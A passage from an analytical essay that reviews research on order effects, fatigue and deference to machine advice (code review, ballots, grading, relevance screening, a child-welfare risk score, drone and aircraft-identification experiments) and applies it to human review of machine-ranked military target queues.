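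In the approval model, leaving a box unticked is a rejection by default, so q = 0. Yes/no questions could raise endorsement because people consider more of the items (θ rises) or because they say yes to some items without considering them (q rises), which survey researchers call acquiescence. Suppose people consider two thirds of the items on a list and 60% of those apply, so they tick 40% of the whole list. If yes/no questions lead them to consider five sixths of the items and they say no to the rest, endorsement rises to 50%. It also rises to 50% if they still consider only two thirds but say yes to 30% of the items they don't consider.

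These are opposite outcomes for target review, because reviewers examine more targets in one case and approve targets they haven't examined in the other.

In *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) argue that people think more about the options when they must answer yes or no to each one. They compared this format with select-all lists 16 times, across two web surveys and one paper survey of students at Washington State University. Students marked an average of 4.1 options on the select-all lists and said yes to an average of 5.0 in the yes/no format. In the web surveys, they spent about two and a half times as long on the yes/no questions. Some of the extra time went on clicking "no", but Smyth and colleagues think the difference is too large for clicking alone to explain.

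The researchers also split the students by speed. Students who took longer than average over a select-all list marked 5.6 options, and the rest marked 3.7. In the yes/no format, speed made little difference (5.2 and 5.0). The researchers had shown ten lists in both original and reverse order. On eight of these, the faster students were significantly more likely to mark an option in the first three positions than in the last three, as limited attention would predict. The slower students showed this effect on only one.

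This is good evidence that hurried people neglect the bottom of a select-all list, but the speed comparison is weaker than it looks. Ticking a box takes time, so students with more to tick will be slower even if everyone reads with the same care. The article supports the idea that yes/no questions make people consider more items, but it doesn't report whether order affected answers in that format, so it doesn't show that yes/no questions remove position bias.

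To test for acquiescence, Smyth and colleagues added a "don't know" or "neutral" option to two of the yes/no questions. This should have reduced the number of yes answers if undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable, but it did not. On a question about college sports, the new option mostly replaced no answers, which suggests that undecided students had been saying no, at least about sports teams. A few students treated the yes/no questions like a select-all list and marked only the yes answers. On average 2.7% of students did this, with a high of 11.3% on one question.

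*Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"* (Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues, 2015) repeated these tests with adults across Great Britain, some online and some in face-to-face interviews. Participants said which of eight measures would reduce poverty and which of eight neighbourhood features they liked. The yes/no format again took longer and produced many more endorsements. The average endorsement rate rose from 36% to 61% for the poverty measures and from 49% to 72% for the neighbourhood features.

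But two of the findings that supported the deeper-thought explanation did not replicate. People who spent at least the average time on the select-all list of poverty measures still chose only 3.7 of them, compared with 5.3 in the yes/no format. Faster people were also no more likely than slower ones to concentrate on the top half of the list. This second test was less sensitive than the original because the researchers did not reverse the lists, so they couldn't separate an option's position from its popularity.

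The researchers later interviewed 37 of the participants about how they reached their answers to six of the poverty questions. Almost all the answers people gave without thinking were "yes", and such answers were more common online than face to face. One person explained, "To tell you the truth, I just clicked it". People who thought about a question but remained undecided also tended to say yes.

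These interviews probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers planned to choose half of the interviewees because they had agreed with opposite statements in the earlier survey, a typical sign of acquiescence. Still, the interviews show that people can answer a yes/no question without thinking, and that they may default to yes even when saying no takes just as little effort. Nicolaas and colleagues still recommend the yes/no format until others replicate their results, because earlier research found that it produces better data.

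Lau and Kennedy asked about bad experiences in their 2018 experiment partly to get around this dispute. People have little reason to claim a bankruptcy or an addiction they never had, but some reason to conceal a real one, so higher figures are probably more accurate. This argument is reasonable for those questions, but it is not the same as checking answers against records. Callegaro and colleagues found that the few studies that tried to validate answers were inconclusive, and they suggest that acquiescence may contribute to the higher figures alongside deeper thought.

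The answer people give by default may therefore depend on the question. If people who aren't thinking deny bad experiences, neglect towards the end of a list should reduce yes answers there, as it seems to have done in Pew's family question. If they accept flattering descriptions of their character, neglect should raise yes answers at the end. The −1.4 points for character fits this, but is too close to zero to be evidence for it. If some people say yes by default and others say no, the order effect could vanish even though people neglect later items, and the same could happen with approval rates.

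None of these experiments could rule that out, because the researchers didn't know which answers were true and so couldn't calculate the equivalent of the approval gap at each position. The lists were also short, at 6 to 15 items that took seconds to read. A batch of 20 target folders takes much more work, so fatigue could produce a position effect that wouldn't appear in these surveys.

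## Do decisions change towards the end of a list that must be finished?

The survey lists took seconds to read, so respondents had no time to tire. Code reviewers, voters and university graders work through longer lists, usually in an order that isn't meant as a recommendation, such as alphabetical order. Trust in a ranker can't explain a change towards the end of such a list, so the remaining possible explanations are changes in attention and the influence of earlier items.

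### Code review

Before programmers add new code to a shared project, a colleague usually reviews it. On GitHub, a widely used site for such projects, a proposed change is called a pull request, and the site lists the changed files alphabetically. A file with a fault the reviewer overlooks is accepted if the change goes ahead, so the default verdict is approval. If reviewers neglect the later files, the result should match the first predicted case, in which they approve more invalid items at the bottom of the list.

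Fregnan, Braz and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects for *First Come First Served* (2022), and 26,685 of those pull requests had at least one review comment. Files further down the list received fewer comments, with a rank correlation of −0.20 between position and comments. This held after they accounted for the number of changed lines and for test files, which attract few comments and tend to come late in alphabetical order. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) estimates the fall at around 16% per file. At that rate, the fifth file would get about half as many comments as the first (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50).

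Later files may also have had fewer faults to comment on, so the researchers ran an experiment with faults they planted themselves. They asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review five short files, without telling them that the first and last files each contained a fault. One was a corner-case error that denied a discount to customers at one membership level, although the documentation promised it to them. The other was a missing "break" statement that doubled the UK shipping cost. The file with the corner-case error came first for 56 participants and last for the other 50. The researchers renamed the files so that both orders looked alphabetical.

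Treating a missed fault as an approval gives these results:

| Fault | Missed when its file came first | Missed when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 22 of 56 (39%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Missing break | 24 of 50 (48%) | 32 of 56 (57%) |

Detection of the corner-case fault fell from 61% (34 of 56) to 36% (18 of 50) when its file came last, a 64% drop in the odds of finding it (found ÷ missed). The change for the missing break was not statistically significant (p = 0.35).

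Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the corner case took more effort to find than the missing break. To notice the corner case, a reviewer had to compare the documentation with the code, whereas an experienced programmer can recognise a missing break without understanding the rest of the code. If they are right, position matters most when an item needs careful reading, as a target folder does. But the experiment doesn't establish that position affected the two faults differently. Detection fell by 25 percentage points for one and 9 for the other, and that 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 26 points.

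The result is clearer when the two faults are combined. Of the 50 participants who found exactly one fault, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. A split that uneven would be unlikely if position made no difference (p ≈ 0.02). There is also no sign that people stopped looking once they had found a fault, as a searcher might stop at a good enough result. Of the 60 participants who found the fault in the first file, 43% also found the one in the last, compared with 35% of the 46 who missed the first.

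Reduced attention is the most likely cause. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, although they may have spent some of the extra time settling into the task. If people who scrutinised a file would have caught its fault 90% of the time, the corner-case figures imply that the share of participants who scrutinised the file fell from 67% to 40% over five files. Participants may instead have become more reluctant to report problems. The researchers could have checked this by counting objections to sound code, the equivalent of rejecting valid items, but they report no such count, so we can't calculate the approval gap.

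Most participants did not notice the effect. Afterwards, 77 of the 106 said that position had not influenced whether they found the corner-case fault. Asking target reviewers whether they tire towards the end of a batch may be just as uninformative.

Code review also differs from item-by-item approval because reviewers comment on individual files but approve the pull request as a whole, so nobody had to record a decision on the fifth file. Having to decide on each file separately might have made reviewers look more closely, as the yes/no format may have done for respondents to one of Pew's survey questions.

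### Code review in practice

Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, looked for the same pattern in a large commercial project, the programming tool IntelliJ IDEA. From 51,566 reviews, they analysed the 9,475 that had several changed files and at least one comment on them. Files lower on the list again received fewer comments, but the correlation was weaker, at −0.12. They did not adjust for what the files contained, so some of this small effect could come from test files and other routine code that appear late in alphabetical order.

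They also identified 235 reviews in which somebody commented on a file that reviewers had passed over in an earlier round. These files are a more direct sign of neglect than a low number of comments. The researchers measured their position by reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the first file, 0.5 for the second and so on. The highest overlooked file in each review had an average reciprocal rank of 0.36, compared with 0.54 for the highest commented file in all the reviews, so the overlooked files tended to be lower on the list. But the reviews containing them were also longer, with 21 files on average instead of 15, which would lower the figure even if position had no effect.

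Comments matter less than whether faults get through. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) tried to measure this in *Does Order Matter?*, using 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as faulty if the next pull request that changed it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position were faulty, compared with 61.5% in thirtieth.

This is the direction we would expect if reviewers neglected later files and approved them by default, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between position and faults was only 0.022. The measure also labels 57% of all files as faulty, partly because it relies on words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' notes and doesn't establish whether the fault existed at the time of the earlier review. The share of faulty files varied much more with the size of the pull request than with position. It was over 60% in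 pull requests with two or three files, 35% in those with ten, and over 59% in those with more than 20. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so some of the rise from the first position to the thirtieth may reflect the size of the pull request.

Rahman and colleagues' result on list length may be more relevant to target review. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60% (1 − 0.913¹⁰). Neglect doesn't explain all of this drop, because large pull requests often include many trivial changes, such as the same renaming repeated across files. But if reviewers read every item in a long list a little less closely, comparing the top of the list with the bottom would miss the loss, and an analyst would have to compare long batches with short ones.

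### Ballot propositions

On a long American ballot, voters may choose candidates for a dozen offices and then vote yes or no on several propositions, which are proposed laws or constitutional amendments. Someone who has stopped thinking can leave a question blank or vote no, which keeps things as they are. Either way the proposition loses a yes vote, so the default verdict is rejection. If voters neglect the later propositions, approvals should therefore fall towards the bottom of the ballot, as in the second predicted case.

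Everyone in a given place sees ballot questions in the same order, but the number of local contests varies between places, so the same statewide proposition comes later on the ballot for some voters than for others. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, used this variation as a natural experiment. Voters who had faced more decisions before a contest were more likely to abstain or use a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo or for the first candidate listed. They estimate that without fatigue from earlier decisions, abstentions would have been 8% lower and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

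*The effects of choice context on decision-making*, an earlier analysis that uses the same kind of variation, reports that moving a proposition down ten places increased no votes by 1.3 percentage points and blank answers by 0.7 points. If both figures are shares of all ballots, yes votes fell by 2 points. If half of the voters who consider a proposition support it, the share who considered it would have fallen by 4 points (2 ÷ 0.5). The effect is much smaller than the one in the code review experiment, but it was enough to change the result of close votes.

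The economist John Matsusaka (2016), by contrast, found that propositions at the top of the ballot had no advantage in California or Texas. Texas draws lots for the order of its propositions, so those at the top should be no more popular on average than those at the bottom. California's order is not random, so he controlled for public opinion before the election.

The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because one method can detect smaller effects than the other. Augenblick and Nicholson compared the same proposition at different positions, so its popularity cancelled out. Matsusaka compared different propositions, whose popularity varies widely. Suppose approval rates have a standard deviation of 12 points across propositions. Comparing 100 propositions near the top with 100 near the bottom would then give a standard error of 1.7 points (12 × √(2 ÷ 100)), so an effect of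 2 points would usually go undetected.

The studies also differ in how much voters had to decide while filling in the ballot. In the natural experiment, a low position meant that voters had already made more decisions, including choices between candidates. Texas usually votes on propositions in odd-numbered years, when there are no major candidate races, so voters reach even the last proposition after few other decisions. In California, many propositions are controversial enough that voters may make up their minds before they see the ballot, so fatigue would have less effect on their votes.

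Matsusaka did find that propositions had lower approval rates on long ballots than on short ones, though he considered this weaker causal evidence than his results on order. As with pull requests, a longer list may affect every item on it. Voters who see a long ballot may decide to reject anything they haven't already heard of, which would reduce support for the first proposition as much as for the last.

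Neither study can show whether tired voters made worse decisions, because a proposition has no independently correct answer. Approvals fell in Augenblick and Nicholson's results, which fits the second case, but we can't check whether the gap in approval between valid and invalid items also narrowed.

### Grading in alphabetical order

People who grade students' work online have to score every submission, so their task is closer to item-by-item approval than voting is. Canvas, the most widely used online grading system in American and Canadian universities, sorts submissions alphabetically by surname unless the grader changes the setting.

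In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) analysed University of Michigan records from 2014 to 2022. After cleaning, their main sample had about 10 million scores given by people. Submissions that a grader marked 50th to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten, after adjusting for students' previous grades and other characteristics. If scores follow a bell curve and 90% of the first ten would pass, a drop of that size would reduce the pass rate to 86%.

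The decline also appeared when graders worked in an order unrelated to surname, so worse work by students with late surnames is unlikely to explain it. When graders worked backwards from Z to A, the disadvantage moved to students with early surnames. UMSI's *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), an account of the research from the university's School of Information, reports that about 5% of graders did this. They chose to work backwards, so this is not a true experiment, but it is hard to see why students with early surnames would do worse work only for those graders.

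The size of the disadvantage for late surnames is less certain. According to the paper's text, students with surnames from U to Z scored 0.15 standard deviations lower under alphabetical grading than under random order, and students at the start of the alphabet gained about as much. But the chart of these results runs only from −0.02 to 0.02. The chart is more plausible, because UMSI reports a gain of 0.3 points out of 100 for early surnames and a loss of 0.3 for late ones. If that 0.6-point gap is about 0.04 standard deviations, as in the chart, one standard deviation is about 15 points, which is a normal spread for marks, whereas the text's figures would make it only about 2 points. According to Pei's list of publications, the journal *Management Science* asked for a major revision of the paper.

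Grading has no obvious default verdict. A grader who barely reads a submission could give it full marks because they saw no mistakes, or a mediocre mark because nothing stood out. Since scores fell, the default could have been a low mark, as in the second predicted case. Graders may also have become stricter without reading any less closely. None of the four cases describes this change in criterion, because it doesn't involve trust.

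The other results suggest some of both. Students requested more regrades of later submissions, even compared with earlier ones that had the same score, which Pei and colleagues interpret as a sign of worse grading. Comments on later work were also more negative and less polite, which looks more like irritation than neglect. But students rarely complain about a mark that is too high, so regrade requests reveal only marks that are too low, the equivalent of rejecting a valid item. If tired graders also overlooked errors in weak work, these data would not show it.

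Pei and colleagues excluded assignments with fewer than three different scores, such as those marked only pass or fail, so their results do not directly cover yes/no verdicts. They suspect that fatigue is a major cause. Learning could also contribute, since a grader who has seen the same mistake 30 times may spot it more readily and deduct more for it. That would lower scores, but it would also make grading more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the extra complaints.

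### The influence of earlier items

A reviewer's verdict can also depend on the items they have just seen, even if they are not tired or influenced by rank. In a randomly ordered list, strong and weak items are equally likely to come before any given position, so these effects mostly average out. In a list sorted from strong to weak, an item's position largely determines what comes before it, so the influence of earlier items can look like position bias.

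One such influence is a tendency to alternate between approving and refusing. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that US asylum judges and loan officers, among others, were less likely to approve a case if they had approved the one before. They attribute this mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar outcomes makes a different one more likely. A judge who has granted asylum twice in a row may think the next applicant is unlikely to deserve it too, and look harder for reasons to refuse.

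In a contrast effect, the previous item's quality influences the next decision, rather than the verdict it received. An ordinary application looks worse after an excellent one and better after a poor one. This can produce the same pattern as alternation, because people usually approve excellent applications and reject poor ones. Chen and colleagues could not completely rule out contrast as an explanation for their results.

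The first few items can also set a lasting standard. Scholer and colleagues (2013) studied people who judged how relevant documents were to a search topic. Click research also concerns relevance, but in this experiment everyone had to judge every document. Some participants began with highly relevant documents, some with moderately relevant ones and some with irrelevant ones, then all judged the same mixed set. Those who had begun with only irrelevant documents rated the later set as more relevant than the others did, apparently because the first documents had lowered their expectations.

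### What sorting from strong to weak would do

The approval model can show how each influence would look in a sorted queue. The reviewer in this example scrutinises every item with a d′ of 2.56, and the sizes of the three effects are invented:

| Influence | Valid items approved, top → bottom | Invalid items approved, top → bottom | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 87% → 89% | 8% → 10% | Almost no effect of rank |
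| Contrast | 84% → 94% | 6% → 16% | Distrust of the ranking |
| Standard set by the first items | 90% → 78% | 10% → 4% | Trust in the ranking |

Suppose a reviewer tends to alternate, with a criterion 0.2 higher after an approval and 0.2 lower after a rejection. In the earlier example of a good ranking, an unbiased reviewer approved 86% of items at the top and 58% at the bottom, so most items in both places follow an approval. The average criterion is therefore only about 0.1 higher at the top. No decision precedes the first item, so if it is valid it would have a 90% chance of approval, compared with 87% for a valid item in second place. An analyst could mistake this small drop for an advantage of being first.

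Contrast could have a larger effect. If the criterion is 0.3 higher after a strong item and 0.3 lower after a weak one, the reviewer is strict at the top, where every item follows a strong one, and lenient at the bottom. Trust in the ranking has the opposite effect, so a reviewer subject to both could approve equally good items at the same rate throughout the list, which would hide how much they deferred to the ranker.

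The first items have the opposite effect. A reviewer who starts with the best-documented targets may come to expect that much evidence from all of them. In the example, the criterion starts at zero and rises to 0.5 as the reviewer gets used to strong items. Approvals then fall for both valid and invalid items, as they would if the reviewer believed that low-ranked items were worse. Both explanations can lead to identical approval rates, with the same d′ at both ends of the list. A researcher who looked only at a sorted queue could therefore mistake a higher standard for trust in the machine's ranking.

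Past approvals can also have the opposite effect if evaluators remember more than their latest verdict. Pei and colleagues describe research on a high-stakes hiring process in which candidates were more likely to fail if the evaluators had previously been generous. If evaluators keep a rough count of everyone they have passed, they would pass many of the strong candidates at the top of a sorted queue and then become stricter towards the bottom. A tendency to alternate depends on the latest verdict, so it would make them slightly stricter at the top instead.

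Contrast and alternation are less likely to explain the results from code review and grading. Fregnan and colleagues switched the two faulty files while keeping both orders alphabetical, and Canvas sorted students by name. Contrast and alternation might affect individual submissions, but they would not produce a steady fall in scores when the order is unrelated to quality, because on average a strong submission is as likely to come before the 50th as before the 10th.

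The verdicts can help separate alternation from contrast. After mistakenly rejecting a strong item, a reviewer would be more lenient towards the next one under alternation, because they have just said no, but stricter under contrast, because they have just seen something good. The test needs an independent measure of each item's strength, and many verdicts, because a careful reviewer rarely makes such mistakes.

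To reduce the effect of the first items, Scholer and colleagues suggest showing assessors documents of varying relevance early on, so that they set a balanced standard. A reviewer working through a queue sorted from strong to weak may instead approve many strong targets before seeing a weak one.

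## Are people readier to approve what a machine has put first?

The code files, ballots and student work in those studies came in an order that nobody meant as advice. The closest civilian match to a ranked target queue is the screening of research papers, where people often work down a list that software has sorted by likely relevance and have to include or exclude each paper they reach.

### Screening a machine-ranked list

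A systematic review tries to find every study on a question, so the reviewers may have to read thousands of abstracts. In *Use of community engagement interventions to improve child immunisation*, the team first screened 1,000 randomly chosen abstracts. Software then used their decisions to rank the rest by how likely they were to qualify, and kept updating the ranking as the team worked. The team planned to stop after excluding 500 abstracts in a row, but they never had a run that long, so two people judged every abstract.

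*Evaluation of an automatic article selection method for timelier updates* reports that researchers consider it safe to let software set the order in which people read studies, but advise against letting it discard low-scoring studies automatically. If people read the whole list, a bad order won't make them miss relevant studies unless it affects their verdicts.

People may be readier to approve what a machine has put first. According to *A scoping review of clusters of multiple long-term conditions*, which used a similar program, articles screened first are "less likely to be erroneously missed". If so, reviewers are more likely to wrongly exclude articles further down the ranking, either because they are less alert by then or because they are readier to include what the machine has put first. A second reviewer working down the same ranking wouldn't reveal this, because both would tend to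 make the same mistakes.

Lawyers use similar software to find the relevant documents in a large collection. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) describes a system in which the reviewer assesses each document as the software retrieves it. When software learns from these assessments, a bias can reinforce itself. A reviewer who accepts doubtful documents because they are near the top trains the software to rank similar documents highly. A targeting system that learned from approvals would have the same problem.

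A short search found no study of this kind of review that varied the ranks, or what reviewers knew about the ranks, and measured the effect on verdicts. The closest evidence comes from research on how to test search engines.

### The same documents in two orders

To compare search engines, researchers ask assessors to judge whether each document in a large pool is relevant to a topic. TREC, the main American evaluation programme, traditionally hid the ranking from assessors, because assessors who knew that many search engines had ranked a document highly might overrate it. Its Japanese counterpart, NTCIR, put the most promising documents first so that assessors would quickly learn what a relevant document looks like.

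Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, compared the two approaches. They hired 24 computer science students to judge pools of about 200 documents each, for 160 topics. On each topic, four students worked from a random order and four from a ranked one, which began with the documents that the most search systems had returned. The students didn't know that there were two kinds of list. They usually worked from top to bottom and spent about 15 seconds on each document. (The 2022 paper corrects an earlier version that contained a major bug.)

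In the ranked lists, the students labelled many more documents as relevant near the top than further down. Sakai and colleagues point out that the ranking may have been good, the students may have overrated what they saw early, or both. The random lists showed no clear trend, so fatigue and a general preference for early items probably had little effect. If the students did overrate early documents in the ranked lists, the cause must have been specific to sorted lists. They could have noticed that the good documents came first, as the online shoppers did, or the strong early documents could have raised their standards for the rest.

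The order did seem to affect which documents the students accepted. Sakai and colleagues used each set of labels to rank 36 search systems, then checked how often two sets agreed on which of two systems was better. Converted to percentages, their results on one common measure were as follows:

| Labels compared | Agreement on which system is better |
|---|---|
| Both from random lists | 95% |
| Both from ranked lists | 96% |
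| One from each | 92% |

The difference was statistically significant on three of the four measures, but the test assumes independent comparisons, even though the comparisons reuse the same eight sets of labels. Sakai and colleagues conclude that ranked lists make assessors favour documents that many systems returned.

However, this doesn't show that the students trusted the ranking. The four students given a random list for a topic all had the same one, so any effect of order, including fatigue, would make labels within each group more alike. And if the students had relied heavily on rank, those who shared a ranked list should have agreed more than those who shared a random one. Agreement was about the same, at 0.42 for ranked lists and 0.43 for random ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

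Sakai and colleagues released their data, which would allow a more direct test. Every document has four labels from the ranked lists and four from the random lists, so an analyst could check whether the documents at the top of the ranked lists got better labels there than in the random lists.

In a 1988 experiment by Eisenberg and Barry, which Sakai and colleagues describe, people showed the opposite of deference. Given 15 documents in order from best to worst, they underrated the early ones on a seven-point scale. They may have been saving the highest ratings for something better. This is less likely in an approval task, because a yes/no verdict has no higher rating to save.

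### A risk score that was sometimes wrong

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing its child-welfare hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The workers decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate. The score was based on the estimated chance that a child would be placed outside the home or reported again. When the estimated risk of placement was high enough, the software labelled the call a "mandatory" screen-in, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

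In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a model that showed workers some wrong scores because a glitch had fed it incorrect inputs. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data cover 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017, including calls from before the tool was introduced.

| Calls | Share screened in |
|---|---|
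| Correct label "mandatory", before the tool | 58% |
| Correct label "mandatory", after the tool | 71% |
| Displayed label "mandatory" | 66% |
| Displayed label "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, all other calls | About 30% |

The tool changed the workers' decisions, but they didn't follow it blindly. They were good at noticing when a score was too low, presumably because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, they screened in calls that should have been labeled "mandatory" about as often as calls that were.

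The screeners were worse at noticing when a score was too high. Among calls with similar displayed scores, they screened in overestimated and correctly scored calls at similar rates, except in the highest-scoring group. This mistake is the more worrying one for target review, where it would mean approving a target because its score was too high.

Even in the highest group, workers screened in 57% of the calls mistakenly labeled "mandatory". Before they had the tool, they screened in calls that truly belonged in that category at almost the same rate. The label therefore probably led workers to screen in some lower-risk calls. But they may have followed it to save the effort of asking a supervisor, rather than because they trusted it.

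The hotline also wasn't a purely item-by-item task. Workers screened in about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived, probably because the county investigates as many as it can, so the calls competed with each other. These workers had also learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started later would be as good at spotting the score's errors.

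### Advice from a robot

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied a harder task with much less evidence to check. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

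Each of the 135 laboratory participants and 423 online participants completed 12 rounds. When the robot disagreed, laboratory participants changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. Online participants changed theirs 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

These figures combine right and wrong advice. To separate them for the laboratory experiment, let w be the share of wrong advice that participants followed and r the share of right advice. If their first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in the others, then

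0.721w + 0.279r = 0.583 (all changed answers)

0.721w − 0.279r = 0.183 (the loss of accuracy).

This gives w = 53% and r = 72%. Participants could somewhat tell right advice from wrong, but they still followed wrong advice more than half the time. The same calculation for the online experiment gives 70% for wrong advice and 62% for right advice. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that people were more likely to change an answer that was wrong, so it is safer to rely on the laboratory figures.

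Participants couldn't look at the symbols again, while a target reviewer can reread the folder. But like many reviewers, they never found out whether they were right. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the stakes seem to have made them more cautious about advice that would lead to an attack.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then switch their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

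Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. This rate is much lower than in the robot experiments, at least partly because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted them in half the rounds. If they switched only when contradicted, they switched in 46% of those rounds.

Describing the AI as extensively tested rather than still in testing raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points. A ranker's official credentials may therefore matter less than what a reviewer already thinks of such systems.

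The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets switched in 14% of rounds and the public in 23%. Elsewhere the paper gives 6.5% and 11.6%, but by either set of figures the cadets' rate is a little over half the public's. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in training (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

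Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps people rely on AI to the right degree. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, especially from an adviser they know little about.

The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the easier rounds. This figure also understates how much they deferred because, judging by the number of rounds (1,592), it appears to be a share of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. If their first answers were right 52% of the time, wrong advice would have contradicted them in about 26% of the rounds, and they would have followed it about a third of the time (9 ÷ 26).

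### From a recommendation to a rank

A recommendation is a verdict on an item. A score is a matter of degree, so it implies a verdict only once somebody chooses a cut-off. A rank gives only an order. If a machine gives three targets confidence scores of 99%, 98% and 97%, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, the same as if the scores were 90%, 50% and 10%.

*Assessing the effectiveness of healthy weight interventions in the early years* shows the practical difference between a rank and a score. The reviewers let software rank the abstracts and stopped reading when they were finding few new studies. They then had it score the unread abstracts from 0 to 100 and checked those above 30. They couldn't have used a rank as this cut-off, because the 500th abstract might be promising in one search but not in another.

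A cut-off may also matter in the dispute about Lavender. In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues say that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If so, the commanders' cut-off turned scores into recommendations, and everyone who scored above it had the same recommendation, whatever their rank.

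Similarly, a machine that nominates ten targets has in effect recommended all ten. The experiments on advice therefore suggest that reviewers may approve too many of its nominations. But this deference would create position bias only if reviewers also took the order to show how strongly the machine recommended each target. The search users who trusted the first result no more than the others didn't seem to take the order that way.

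The hotline gives some evidence that people respond to how high a score is. After the hotline adopted the tool, workers screened in more of the highest-risk calls and fewer of the low- and moderate-risk ones. But they saw a number meant to measure risk, whereas a reviewer who sees only a rank may not know what the ranking is based on.

### The most valuable target may have the weakest evidence

Suppose a machine ranks four targets by military value multiplied by the chance that it has identified them correctly. The numbers are invented:

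| Rank | Target | Value if correctly identified | Chance that identification is correct | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspected command post | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 2 | Missile store | 60 | 80% | 48 |
| 3 | Radar station | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| 4 | Fuel depot | 20 | 95% | 19 |

The command post comes first even though its identification is the weakest. Ranking by value alone would give the same order. If the screen shows only the ranks, a reviewer may assume that the command post has the strongest identification, when the fuel depot does.

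The earlier formula for the most accurate criterion shows how many extra errors this misreading could cause. Suppose 60 of 100 targets like the command post are valid, and a reviewer has a d′ of 2.56. If the reviewer knows that 60% are valid, the best criterion is −0.16, and the reviewer approves about 56 valid targets and 5 invalid ones. If the reviewer thinks that 95% of top-ranked targets are valid, the criterion falls to −1.15, and the reviewer approves about 4 more valid targets and 13 more invalid ones.

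The opposite happens at the bottom of the list. A reviewer who thinks only 60% of targets like the fuel depot are valid would reject about 7 valid ones in every 100 targets, instead of about 1.

A different ranking formula could make the order less misleading. If attacking a wrongly identified building counts as a loss of 100 points, the command post's expected value falls to 20 (60 − 0.4 × 100). The missile store then ranks first with 28, followed by the radar station with 26, the command post with 20, and the fuel depot with 14. But the order still doesn't match the machine's confidence, so the reviewer would need to see the confidence separately.

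Reviewers can separate the machine's assessment from the decision to approve if they understand what the machine measures. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the hotline's score covered only some of the reasons to investigate, so a worker could trust it and still have good reason to decide otherwise. Similarly, a reviewer could accept that the command post is the most important target and still reject it because the evidence is too thin.

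### Distrust after a mistake

People can also rely on machines too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people ignored an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when evidence showed it was more accurate than human judgement. People relied on it even less after seeing it repeat the same mistake, but were more willing to use it when they had some control over its output.

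Most of this research concerns forecasts, such as how well students will do on a course. Research on excessive trust has mostly used tasks whose answers people could in principle check, such as diagnosing a fault. Deciding whether a building is a command post is closer to a diagnosis, so excessive trust may be the greater risk. But Kahn and colleagues give a military example of too little trust. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

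What the machine is asked to judge also matters. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, found that participants often doubted whether a machine could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none said they had followed its advice blindly. Self-reports like these are weak evidence, as they were in the code review experiment. Still, a reviewer might trust a machine to recognise a missile store but not to judge whether attacking it is worth the risk to civilians.

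People can only lose trust in a machine over mistakes they notice. The participants in the robot experiments never learned which advice was wrong, which may help explain why they kept following it. Reliability can also lead people to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more errors of overreliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

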